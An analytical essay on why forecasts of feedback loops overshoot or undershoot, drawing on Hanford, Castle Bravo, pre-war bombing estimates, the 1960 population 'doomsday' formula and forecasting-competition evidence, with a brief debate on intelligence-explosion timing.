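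The errors at Hanford and Bikini both came from treating a large quantity as small. The quantity was a loss of neutrons at Hanford and a supply of fuel at Bikini. Neither could be less than zero, so there was much more room to underestimate them than to overestimate them. A forecaster can therefore get some idea of which way a surprise will go by listing whatever the model sets to zero and asking whether each item would weaken or strengthen the feedback loop.

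There is some reason to expect overlooked factors to weaken feedback loops more often than they strengthen them. Designers must identify what drives a loop to have a design at all, but they can easily overlook something that would slow it down. This supports Armstrong's claim as a tendency. The tendency would have been a poor guide at Bikini, where most of the lithium in the fuel strengthened the reaction in a way the designers had overlooked.

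The rest of the 1954 test series had surprises in both directions. Sonicbomb, an enthusiast's website, reports that two devices gave more than twice their predicted yields, while another, Koon, fell far short at 110 kilotons. The two high results, Bravo and the 11-megaton Romeo, probably count as one surprise, because Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the Bravo device as a scaled-down version of the one in Romeo. Six tests, two of which share a cause, can't establish how often surprises strengthen a loop. Hanford and Bravo can't either, because they are famous for how large their surprises were.

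Bravo shows that a safety margin has to fit the direction of the error. Spare tubes at Hanford protected against a reaction that was too weak, but people at Bikini needed a larger danger area and earlier evacuations to protect them from one that was too strong. A margin of one third, as at Hanford, would have prepared them for eight megatons, the top of the estimated range. Reducing the prediction to allow for friction would have made the preparations even worse.

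Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013) describes Bravo as the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians, with about 665 islanders overexposed to radiation. On Rongelap, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, people mistook the radioactive powder for snow, and many played in it and ate it. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles away, and one of its 23 crew members died of radiation poisoning. Both the yield and the winds contributed to the harm, since the winds determined where the fallout went.

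### Growth that varies from step to step

Xenon and lithium-7 were single surprises that persisted. A loop can also alternate between good and bad luck, and it can then shrink even when its average growth is positive.

Suppose a quantity is equally likely at each step to be multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The typical path shrinks by about 5 per cent a step, even though the average of the two factors, 1.05, suggests growth of 5 per cent. One step of each kind, in either order, multiplies the quantity by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. Over a long run with equal numbers of each, the quantity therefore changes by a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per step.

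Both figures are correct because a few enormous successes raise the average. After two steps, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36. Their average is 1.10, but three of the four are below the starting amount of 1. After twenty steps, the average is 2.65 times the starting amount, but the typical result is 0.35 times that amount and only about one path in four has grown. After a hundred steps, the average is about 130 times the starting amount, but only 14 per cent of paths have grown.

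This happens because growth multiplies. Undoing a fall of 40 per cent takes a rise of 67 per cent, and a good step is a rise of only 50 per cent. For moderate swings, the typical growth rate is roughly the average growth rate minus half the variance, so small fluctuations hardly matter. If the two factors are 1.10 and 1.00, the average growth is again 5 per cent and the typical path grows by 4.9 per cent. Noise turns growth into decline only when the swings are large compared with the average gain.

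The right figure depends on what is being forecast. An investor with equal stakes in a thousand independent ventures of this kind could expect the total to be around 2.65 times as large after twenty steps, even though most of the ventures would have shrunk. Someone forecasting a single venture should expect it to shrink. The same goes for any single loop with large random swings, possibly including an AI that improves itself. A nuclear reaction at working power is different because it contains so many neutrons that the random differences between them average out in every generation.

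This supports Armstrong even if bad surprises are no more common than good ones. But it lowers the typical result, not the average, and it requires luck to vary from step to step.

### A growth rate that nobody knows

A growth rate that is fixed but unknown has different effects. Suppose a quantity grows continuously at either 10 or 30 per cent a year, with equal probability, and compare it with one that certainly grows at 20 per cent. At a growth rate *r*, a quantity is *e*^(*rt*) times its original size after *t* years, where *e* is about 2.718, and it takes (ln *M*)/*r* years to become *M* times as large. The table uses a target of *e*², or about 7.4 times the original size, because growth at 20 per cent reaches it in exactly ten years.

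| Annual growth rate | Size after ten years | Years to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 20% | 7.4 times | 10 |
| 10% | 2.7 times | 20 |
| 30% | 20.1 times | 6.7 |
| Average of the 10% and 30% cases | 11.4 times | 13.3 |

Uncertainty about the growth rate raises the expected size after ten years from 7.4 to 11.4 times the original, but it also increases the expected time to reach the target from ten years to 13.3. Both averages rise because the fast case has more effect on the average size, while the slow case has more effect on the average time. Compared with growth at 20 per cent, the fast case adds 12.7 times the original size after ten years, and the slow case subtracts only 4.7 times. The slow case adds ten years to the time needed, and the fast case removes only 3.3. Mathematicians call the general result Jensen's inequality.

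So a forecaster who ignores this uncertainty will predict an earlier date and a smaller size than the true averages. Armstrong argues that a change will come later or in a weaker form than forecast, but here the expected change is later and larger.

If the possible rates are spread evenly on either side of 20 per cent, the median date stays at ten years and the median size stays at 7.4 times the original. The change is as likely to arrive early as late, but late arrivals miss the ten-year date by more than early ones do.

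The average date also stops being useful if the loop might not grow at all. If growth rates of 0 and 40 per cent are equally likely, the average size after ten years is 27.8 times the original. But there is a 50 per cent chance that the quantity never reaches the target, so the expected date is infinite, however fast it grows in the other case. The chance of reaching the target by a particular year is more informative.

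In the original example, there is no chance of reaching the target within seven years if growth is certain to be 20 per cent. If growth is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, the chance is one half. People who need to be ready for the change should therefore start preparing sooner in the uncertain case, even though its expected date is more than three years later.

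## Does human effort work against a forecast or for it?

People can hear about a coming change and work to prevent it or bring it about, unlike physical obstacles such as the xenon that absorbed neutrons at Hanford. Armstrong's first reason for expecting dramatic forecasts to fail is that forecasters underestimate the people working against the predicted change. His main example is Baldwin's claim that the bomber would always get through. British officials made numerical forecasts based on that fear before the Second World War, so we can see how wrong they were and, to some extent, why.

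### The forecast

Baldwin made the claim in the House of Commons on 10 November 1932, in a debate on disarmament. Airminded, a blog on the history of air power, points out that he was then Lord President of the Council, a cabinet post with no major duties, and not prime minister, as people sometimes say. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1932), the official record, shows that his argument was mostly about volume. The defenders of a large town would have to guard tens or hundreds of cubic miles of air against bombers flying at 20,000 feet or higher. In cloud and fog, they could never put up enough aircraft to have much chance of finding the attackers. He concluded that "the only defence is in offence", by which he meant killing more women and children, more quickly, than the enemy did.

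The casualty figures came from the Air Staff. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of Britain's wartime social services, traces them to the German raids of the First World War, which dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties (1,413 of them fatal), or 16 per ton. In London the rate was 52 per ton for the sixteen night raids and 121 for the two day raids. In 1924, the Air Staff decided it was fair to assume 50 casualties per ton in densely populated areas, a third of them fatal.

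This was a very small sample. According to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015), twenty bombers killed 162 people and injured 432 in London on 13 June 1917. That one raid caused about an eighth of Britain's air-raid casualties during the war.

In another chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss writes that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the number came from, but they went on multiplying by it. The Air Raid Precautions Department then raised it to 72, based on a report that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona in March 1938.

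Meanwhile, the expected weight of bombing kept growing. In 1924, the planners expected 100 tons of bombs to fall on London on the first day and less after that. By 1937, the Air Staff expected 644 tons a day. That year, a committee considering compensation assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it issued a million burial forms to local authorities. A group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

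The Air Staff had already allowed for friction. They estimated that German bombers could carry 2,250 tons a day, and subtracted a third for the bombers that would attack France instead. They then cut the remaining 1,500 tons by 57 per cent, to 644, to allow for fighters, ground defences, counter-offensives, bad weather, forced landings and other losses. Armstrong would later recommend this kind of discount, but even with it their forecast of the attack was much too high.

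### What happened

Britain went to war in September 1939, but the knock-out blow didn't come. Hansard (1944) lists zero civilian deaths from enemy action in 1939. The mass attacks on London began in September 1940. By the end of the war, bombing had killed 51,509 civilians in the United Kingdom, according to the official table in *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*. Flying bombs, rockets and cross-Channel guns brought the total to 60,595.

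The outcomes below come from Titmuss's comparison in *Arithmetic of Stress*, apart from the exact number of deaths.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 600,000 in sixty days | 60,595 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Bombs on London | Close to 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
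| Heaviest day on London | 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons, by Germany's own claim |

The forecast was wrong about both the speed of the attack and the harm each bomb would do. At 50 casualties per ton, the sixty-day forecast of 1.8 million casualties implies 36,000 tons of bombs. Britain received about 71,000 tons, nearly twice as much, but over more than five years. About 57,000 tons had fallen by the end of 1941. Even if they had all fallen within twelve months, the average would have been only 156 tons a day, about a quarter of what the Air Staff expected. Since more tons fell in total than the forecast implied, the low death toll must be due to fewer deaths per ton.

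Radar and fighters mainly affected the speed. Baldwin's argument assumed that defenders could not find bombers in a large, cloudy sky. In February 1935, little more than two years after his speech, British scientists showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft, and by 1940 a chain of coastal radar stations was helping controllers send fighters to the right place. That September the Germans turned mainly to night raids. Fighters still found very few bombers at night for most of the following winter, so Baldwin's description was quite accurate for the worst months of the bombing. One of Armstrong's readers made much the same point, that the bomber did always get through but did less damage than people had expected.

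But a defence can defeat a bombing campaign while letting most of the bombers through. If it shoots down one bomber in ten on each raid, a crew has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten raids and a 4 per cent chance of surviving thirty. Losses accumulated in this way in RAF Bomber Command, where 55,573 of about 125,000 aircrew died.

Titmuss gives several reasons for the low number of casualties per ton. The government's measures to protect civilians may have worked, and Germany's failure to attack at once gave it time to put them in place. The planners had also accepted the old figures uncritically and done little research on what high explosive does. The casualty rate also dropped steeply even a few miles from the centre of London, so evacuating people quite short distances saved lives.

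Radar, shelters and evacuation count as human opposition, but a multiplier drawn from eighteen raids would have been unreliable even if nobody had resisted the bomber. It is hard to say how much each contributed. In night raids on large cities, the rate fell from 52 casualties per ton in the First World War to between 15 and 20 in the Second. Shelters could explain much of that fall, but so could the small sample, or the use of larger bombs, which tend to kill fewer people per ton.

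The forecast probably led to some of the measures that made it wrong. Officials who expected hundreds of thousands of deaths had good reason to plan evacuations and shelters, which reduced the number of deaths. Their figures were therefore more useful as a warning of what might happen to an unprepared country than as a prediction for Britain. But fear of the bomber also encouraged people to build more bombers. Airminded's *It's that quote again* (2019) reproduces an article from the early 1930s arguing that air defence ultimately required a force strong enough to retaliate and make an attack unprofitable.

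The planners also made an error in the opposite direction. They gave much less thought to people who would survive but have nowhere to live than to deaths, injuries and panic, for which the police commissioner requested some 17,000 troops. In built-up areas, each ton of high explosive destroyed about ten houses, made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80 more. For every civilian killed, 35 people lost the use of their homes. About 2.25 million people had become homeless by June 1941, and the scale of the problem surprised the authorities. If a sceptic in 1938 had cut every official estimate by the same proportion, the estimates of deaths would have been more accurate, but the country would have been even less prepared for the homeless.

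### Is a situation easier to change than to preserve?

Armstrong generalises from the bomber that a weapon is powerful only in a particular strategic situation, which includes the other weapons available, the tactics in use and what each side can see. People who lose from that situation will try to change it. He thinks changing a strategic situation is easier than preserving it, and that people have found ways to counter most weapons, many of which weren't obvious when the weapon was new. So a forecaster who had never heard of radar should still have expected something to weaken the bomber.

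Some arithmetic supports the claim that change is easier. If defenders are working on ten independent ideas for stopping bombers, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. Someone who wants the situation to stay as it is needs all ten ideas to fail, because one success is enough for the defenders, as it was for the developers of COVID-19 vaccines.

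But the people who build bombers can also have ten ideas of their own, with the same chances of success. Then the defenders and the attackers are equally likely to be the only side that succeeds, at about 23 per cent each. The situation will probably change, but the argument so far gives no reason to expect the change to favour the defenders.

The forecast that the bomber will "always" get through could be wrong only in the defenders' favour, because a success rate of 100% can't rise. An absolute forecast about an active opponent is therefore a good candidate for a discount. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the number of tons dropped or people killed, which could have turned out higher than the Air Staff expected. Some surprises helped the attackers. In 1938 officials expected the bombers to operate from Germany, but by the time of the mass raids on London, the Germans had captured much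 closer airfields in France and the Low Countries.

As one commenter argued, Baldwin's mistake can also fairly be described as underestimating technological progress, since he didn't foresee radar. When two technologies compete, a forecaster who underestimates one tends to overestimate the effect of the other, so it makes little sense to ask whether he was too optimistic about technology in general.

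### The missile and the problem of hindsight

Another commenter thought Armstrong was explaining the bomber's failure in hindsight. In 1932, one could just as easily have said that bombers were obviously the best way to wage war, so governments would spend heavily on improving them. The commenter then applied Armstrong's rule to the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). A nuclear missile is far worse than an ordinary bomb, so people had an even stronger reason to find a defence against it. By Armstrong's reasoning, it "should have been obvious" that they would soon find one, but no defence yet can reliably stop a large attack.

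In reply, one reader suggested that people had blunted the ICBM in a way, since nobody had fired one in any of the many wars since its invention. Another thought that mutual deterrence, public opinion and the absence of direct wars between great powers had kept governments from seriously trying to build a defence.

The first reply saves the rule by making it too easy to satisfy. Baldwin said that the only defence was the threat of retaliation. If countries refrain from firing missiles because they fear retaliation, that is what he predicted, so it can hardly count against him. The second reply is only partly right about the history. The United States and the Soviet Union both built missile defences, and in 1972 they agreed by treaty to limit them, partly because each feared that a defence would provoke the other into building more missiles. Human effort did change the strategic situation,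 but here it helped to preserve the missile's power.

Armstrong's rule is more reliable if it predicts only that a countermeasure will have some effect. The value of a partial defence depends on how many times the attacker has to succeed. The German air force had to return night after night, so moderate losses could wear it down. A country under attack from 100 nuclear missiles could stop 90 of them and still lose ten cities. One of Armstrong's readers made this comparison, noting that a 10 per cent loss was heavy for a wartime raid but would be acceptable to an attacker who destroyed a city each time. Friction is therefore a much better reason to doubt a threat that builds up over many small successes than one that needs a single large success.

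The hindsight objection still weakens Armstrong's evidence. The Air Staff's deductions for fighters and ground defences show that people could foresee opposition in general, so that part of his argument doesn't rely on knowing what happened. But he also says that people have found counters to most weapons, without giving a list. A fair test would take all the weapons that experts once considered decisive and count how many lost their advantage within a fixed period, such as twenty years. Without that count, the bomber and the ICBM provide only one example on each side.

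The other argument for Baldwin, which Armstrong himself makes, is that the missile proved him right in the end. One of Armstrong's readers argued that the principle of no defence except retaliation had survived, and that Baldwin was wrong only about implementation and timescale, because the bombs of 1940 were too weak. This interpretation is only partly an afterthought, since Baldwin stated the principle himself in 1932. The case can also be made without the missile, because in August 1945, less than thirteen years after the speech, a single American bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima and killed more people than German bombing had killed in Britain throughout the war.

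But the principle came true for a different reason from the one Baldwin gave. He thought defenders couldn't find bombers in the sky. Radar can find a missile, but the missile arrives very fast, and letting even one through is a disaster. A forecaster whose explanation failed deserves less credit for a right answer, because he couldn't have known that a different explanation would take its place. The official planners deserve even less, because they had to provide hospital beds for a war that began in 1939, and a forecast that came true in 1945 was wrong for that purpose.

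### Surprises that people choose

So far, the human effort discussed has worked against the forecast change. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that intelligent effort can also produce surprises in favour of the change. The commenter imagined an observer who had watched life evolve slowly for a billion years and then saw the first humans. The observer thought that human brains might be a thousand times as efficient as evolution, but added that surely not everything would go as expected. The observer would be right to become less certain but wrong to allow only for worse results, because humans looked for the best opportunities and used them.

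Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes the same argument about machines more intelligent than people. Unknown possibilities include terrible investments as well as wonderful ones, but a rational agent picks from the good ones. For example, there might be a financial contract that costs a penny and can lose a quadrillion dollars, but the agent won't be especially interested in buying it.

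In reply, Armstrong partly conceded the point, saying that he had already raised his probability of an early intelligence explosion. He also argued that extra good luck for the AI makes little practical difference in the most extreme scenarios, because its victims die whether it takes five minutes or an hour. Finally, he repeated that most noise is negative, citing his example of random changes to the earth's ecosystem.

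The answer about five minutes and an hour works only because both are too short for anyone to respond. If a forecast says twenty years and a surprise makes it ten, people lose half their time to prepare. The answer also concerns what people should do about a forecast, so it doesn't show that the forecast will tend to be too fast.

Both sides of the dispute over negative noise can be right. Suppose four out of five surprises would lower a project's output by 10 per cent and the fifth would raise it by 10 per cent. Armstrong is then correct that most noise is negative, and a project that has to accept every surprise loses an average of 6 per cent per surprise. But a team that can try out each surprise and keep only the good ones gains an average of 2 per cent per surprise. Evolution works in a similar way. In *Worse Than Random*, Yudkowsky says that the trends of evolution are explained by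 selection, not by mutation, which is random.

The gain depends on being able to test surprises with little loss of output and reject the bad ones. If each test uses up 3 per cent of output, the same team loses 1 per cent on average. And people can't reject every surprise. A team can ignore a new material or algorithm that it finds useless, but the operators at Hanford couldn't avoid xenon, although they could respond to it by filling more tubes. So the commenter's argument applies best to opportunities, and Armstrong's to obstacles that people can't avoid.

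The human example is a single case, and we know about it because it succeeded. Its effect was also slow to appear. In *Surprised by Brains*, an imaginary dialogue, a sceptic says that brains have so far been much less impressive than natural selection, and asks whether hominids' handaxes can compare with what evolution has produced. Toolmakers kept making rather similar handaxes for more than a million years. Anyone who had forecast a rapid takeover when the first ones appeared would have overshot enormously, and the sceptic would have looked sensible for nearly all of that time. The commenter is right about the eventual size of the effect, but the example gives little reason to expect it early.

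Armstrong's two reasons are also in tension. His argument about opposition assumes that clever people will find methods nobody has foreseen, as the inventors of radar did. Radar was a good surprise for the defenders, and it came from their side's deliberate work. If intelligent effort can produce such surprises for people trying to stop a change, it can also produce them for people trying to bring it about, so he can't treat the unknowns on the builders' side as noise. Armstrong thought that opposition mattered less for AI than for bombers. But where there are few opponents and many builders, his reasoning about the bomber suggests that effort will speed the change up.

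Yudkowsky doesn't claim this settles much. He notes that discoveries can bring bad news, such as the speed-of-light limit, which nineteenth-century scientists didn't know about. He also worries that no facts could count against an appeal to unknown opportunities, because he isn't sure how anyone could find out that there were none. An appeal to unknown obstacles has the same weakness. To test either appeal, we need a record of cases in which people wrote down their expectations before measuring the results.

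### The Hiding Hand

Development economists have argued over this question using real projects. In 1967 Albert Hirschman published a study of eleven projects that the World Bank had financed in poor countries. One was a paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which was meant to run on nearby bamboo. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found bamboo elsewhere, and researchers began looking for other plants to replace it. If the planners had known about the flowering, they might never have built the mill.

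Hirschman called the general principle the "Hiding Hand". Planners underestimate both the difficulties of a project and how creative they will be in solving them. The two mistakes can roughly cancel out, and the first can be useful, because it leads people to start projects they wrongly think are easy but are able to finish. The friction argument includes only the first mistake. If the second were usually as large, a simple forecast that ignored both would be about right.

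Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein published a test of the idea in 2016, using data on 2,062 infrastructure projects, including dams, railways, roads and bridges. They compared each project's actual costs and benefits with what planners had forecast. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, creativity should usually raise the benefits above the forecast by more than the difficulties raised the costs. This happened in only about a fifth of the projects. On average, costs were higher than forecast and benefits were lower. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein concluded that the hand is usually "malevolent", since it hides disappointing benefits as well as high costs.

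This is much better evidence than eleven projects or a handful of famous forecasts, and it favours Armstrong. But the test measures only the net result. Suppose planners expect a project to cost 100 million dollars, difficulties add 60 million and clever solutions save 20 million. The accounts show only an overrun of 40 million. So the test shows that creativity usually fails to make up for everything that goes wrong, but not that it is rare or weak. The sample also leaves out abandoned projects, which have no final benefits to measure. Including them would probably have made the results worse for Hirschman.

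Lavagnon Ika, a researcher on project management, replied in 2018 that Flyvbjerg's version of the test attacked a straw man. In his view, Hirschman was interested in how people solve problems once a project is in trouble, and comparing costs and benefits with the original estimates is too narrow a measure of that. It can miss benefits that nobody foresaw, such as skills that people learn on one project and use on another. This is a reasonable defence of Hirschman, whose idea was partly about learning, but it does less to defend the original forecasts. If a road cost more and carried less traffic than its planner promised, the forecast was still wrong, even if the engineers learned a great deal from building it.

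It is less clear how far the result applies to new technologies. A government that has half built a dam can't easily move it to a better river, so its engineers have to deal with whatever they find in the ground. Inventors can often drop a failing method and switch to one that somebody else has just discovered. Good surprises should therefore count for more in invention than in construction, at least until the inventors have settled on a design and started to build.

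## When does a trend fitted to past data overshoot?

A planner can estimate how long a wall will take from how fast a bricklayer works or from how fast the wall has gone up so far. Suppose the bricklayer can lay 100 bricks an hour and works eight hours a day, which gives 800 bricks a day. Over the past month, however, he has averaged only 500 a day because of rain, late deliveries and a broken mixer. The estimate of 800 comes from a mechanism model, which calculates a rate from its causes and includes friction only if somebody adds it. A trend model extends the measured rate of 500, so it already includes the month's average friction, even if the planner doesn't know about the broken mixer.

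Armstrong's argument applies much better to mechanism models than to trend models. A trend model is just as simple, but it overshoots only if friction gets worse or if the forecaster measured the trend in an unusually good period. If friction eases, it undershoots. A planner who reduced the 500 to allow for rain would be counting the rain twice, because the 500 already reflects it.

Nuclear power shows how much the two models can differ. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, report that for several decades experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Over the period they plot, the actual cost generally rose by a factor of two or three. Someone who knew nothing about reactors would at least have predicted the direction correctly by extending the past cost trend.

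### The population formula of 1960

A trend model can still fail badly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a formula to them:

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the date in years. As *t* approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the predicted population grows without limit. They published the result in *Science* and gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

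The curve is a hyperbola with an exponent of almost one, so each doubling takes about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. With 64 years left, the population doubles in about 32 years, then in 16, then in 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Some models of an intelligence explosion have the same property, but exponential growth doesn't, because its doublings all take equally long.

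Von Foerster and his colleagues also proposed a mechanism for the formula. They thought that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster instead of running short of food. But the numbers in the formula came from fitting it to past data. The fit was good, with a typical deviation of about 7 per cent, and the two thousand years of data included ordinary frictions such as the Black Death and two world wars.

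For more than thirty years, the formula if anything underestimated the population. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two later articles in *Science* that checked it, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The table compares the formula with the actual population in billions. The 1990 population figure comes from Cohen's *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992), the 1994 figure from Moffett's *Population Question Revisited* (1994), and the 1997 figure from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997). The 2023 figure is the World Bank's, which Yakovenko used to refit the curve in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025).

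| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes that the population was still ahead of the formula at the halfway point in 1994, though on these rounded figures the two were level. After that the formula overshot more and more. It gives about 205 billion people for the start of 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

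The formula stopped working because birth rates fell. In the early 1960s women had about five children each on average. By 2000 they had fewer than three, and they now have a little over two. Parents who expected their children to survive, and who had schooling, city jobs and access to contraception, mostly chose smaller families, and in China the government forced many of them to. The formula assumed that better technology would keep speeding up population growth, as it had in the past. Instead, much of the gain from technology went into raising incomes, and people had fewer children.

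The growth rate fell behind the formula before the population did. To keep up with the formula, the population had to grow by about 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 1.9 per cent in 1975 and 2.5 per cent in 1987. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and was about 1.8 per cent in 1987. So when Umpleby found the population still ahead of the formula, it was already growing too slowly to stay there. It stayed ahead for a few more years because of its existing lead. Moffett explains that poor countries also had so many young people that numbers kept rising after the growth rate had dropped.

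The formula would have failed before 2026 even if birth rates hadn't fallen. By 2023, it required the population to grow by about a quarter every year, which means roughly a baby a year for every woman of childbearing age. Yakovenko argues more generally that growth of this kind has to break down once the time the population takes to grow substantially is comparable to a human lifespan. A reader in 1960 could have made that argument without foreseeing anything about contraception, and would have had good reason to distrust the curve's last few decades.

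### How seriously the authors meant it

They didn't mean the exact day. Their own fit left an uncertainty of five and a half years either way, and Yakovenko explains that 13 November was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite, and was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble that accelerating growth would cause. He wanted people to limit births deliberately, for example through heavy taxes on families with more than two children. (Time added that he had three.)

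But the authors did take the trend seriously. They argued that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more, and they claimed they could predict "doomsday" to within about ten years. The fairest reading is probably that they were forecasting what would happen unless people changed their behaviour. People did change it, mostly without the taxes, but the forecast included no estimate of how likely that was.

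The stated uncertainty was also much too small because it left out the chance that the curve had the wrong shape. *End of the world in 2026?* reproduces the fit and finds that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also matches the data reasonably well. In a long-range forecast, the chance that the formula is wrong is usually a larger risk than the error within the formula.

Trends can also break upwards. Yakovenko found that the 1960 hyperbola fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000. Before that, population grew more slowly, along a curve that would not have become infinite until 3130. If that earlier trend had continued, there would now be about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the actual number. He attributes the faster growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Von Foerster and his colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted the 1960 hyperbola's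 date for infinite population to within 110 years, but on Yakovenko's fit she would have missed it by about eleven centuries. A forecast extrapolated from this series would have been far too low if made in 1700 and far too high if made in 1960.

Yakovenko's own forecast, which replaces the infinity with a symmetrical peak, also has a problem. The population reaches 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls to 5.82 billion by 2062, the number his curve gives for 1998. That is a loss of 2.4 billion people in 32 years. About 60 million people die each year, so at that rate the loss would take about forty years even if nobody had another child. Deaths will rise as populations age, but the forecast would still require an almost complete end to births or some catastrophe. Although his curve fits three centuries of data well, a crude mechanism model that only counts births and deaths shows that the second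 half of the peak is very unlikely.

### Ceilings that don't show in early data

Many kinds of growth have a ceiling. A new product runs out of customers, for example. The standard curve for this is the logistic, which is shaped like an S. Its growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has used up:

growth rate = *r* × (1 − *N*/*K*)

where *r* is the initial growth rate, *N* is the quantity and *K* is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still at 90 per cent of its initial rate, and at half the ceiling it is at 50 per cent.

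Suppose three quantities start at 1 and initially grow at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year. The first has a ceiling of 100, the second has a ceiling of 1,000 and the third has no ceiling.

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 | 60 | 129 | 148 |
| 15 | 95 | 644 | 1,808 |

After five years, the quantities are nearly the same. After fifteen, the forecaster who assumed there was no ceiling is wrong by a factor of 19 in one case and nearly 3 in another. Analysing the first five years of data more carefully wouldn't have helped much. The forecaster needed other information about the ceiling, such as the number of possible customers.

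Early data can also make forecasts too low, so this argument for expecting overshoots is weaker than it looks. After five years, the quantity with no ceiling has reached 12.2. If somebody undercounts it by 10 per cent, they get 11.0, the same value as for a quantity with a ceiling of 100. A forecaster who expected an S-curve would then infer a ceiling that doesn't exist, and the forecast would be far too low ten years later.

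The biologists Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed made an error of this kind in 1920, when they fitted a logistic curve to the population of the United States and got a ceiling of about 197 million. The country passed that number in the late 1960s and now has more than 330 million people. A logistic curve would also have been wrong about world population for most of history, because it assumes a falling growth rate and the actual rate was rising. Willms showed in 2010 that the data no longer supported the 1960 formula, then proposed curves with a ceiling and five adjustable numbers. Those curves can fit a bend that has already happened, but that doesn't show they would have predicted it.

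A ceiling makes a forecast overshoot only if the quantity gets near it during the forecast period, so knowing that growth must eventually stop isn't enough to predict an overshoot.

### How well extrapolation works

Forecasting competitions provide a broader test, because researchers try the same methods on many series and compare the forecasts with what happened. One of these methods, the damped trend, assumes that growth will gradually weaken. If sales have been rising by 10 units a year, a straight-line trend adds 100 over the next ten years. A damped trend with a damping factor of 0.9 adds 9 in the first year, 8.1 in the second, and so on. The total increase is about 59 after ten years and can never exceed 90.

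Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie tested damping in 1985 on 1,001 series from an earlier competition and found that it made forecasts more accurate, especially further ahead. In two later competitions, with 3,003 and 100,000 series, forecasts with damped trends again did better on average than forecasts from the same method without damping. This is good evidence that measured trends tend to weaken, and it supports a form of Armstrong's claim for models that already contain ordinary friction.

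However, damping also weakens downward trends. If sales have been falling by 10 units a year, the damped forecast is higher than the undamped one. So these results show that forecasters should expect less change than a trend implies, whether the trend is up or down. This may be partly because a short run of data can exaggerate the trend by chance. The competitions mostly used business and economic series, with forecasts only a few years ahead, so they provide little evidence about how a technology will change over thirty years.

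Farmer and Lafond tested extrapolation on the cost records of 53 technologies, mostly industrial chemicals but also transistors, televisions, milk and beer. For every possible date in each record, they measured the average rate of change over the previous five years and extended it for up to twenty years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts.

In forecasts of up to eleven years, progress showed no statistically significant tendency to be slower or faster than the trend. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test. If the friction argument applied fully to trend models, the delay should have been easier to find.

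The errors could still be large. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the error is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of one year's random change in the logarithm of cost, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of data. The *τ* comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* comes from having measured the trend badly, and it grows faster because the mistake repeats every year. With five years of data, the two are equal for a forecast five years ahead. For a forecast twenty years ahead, they are 20 and 80. Using sixteen years of data reduces the 80 to 25. The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

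There is reason to think that the test understates overshooting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies would fail to improve, so leaving them out probably removes some of the worst overshoots. Farmer and Lafond checked that removing half of the remaining technologies at random made little difference, but that doesn't show how much difference dropping the 13 made.

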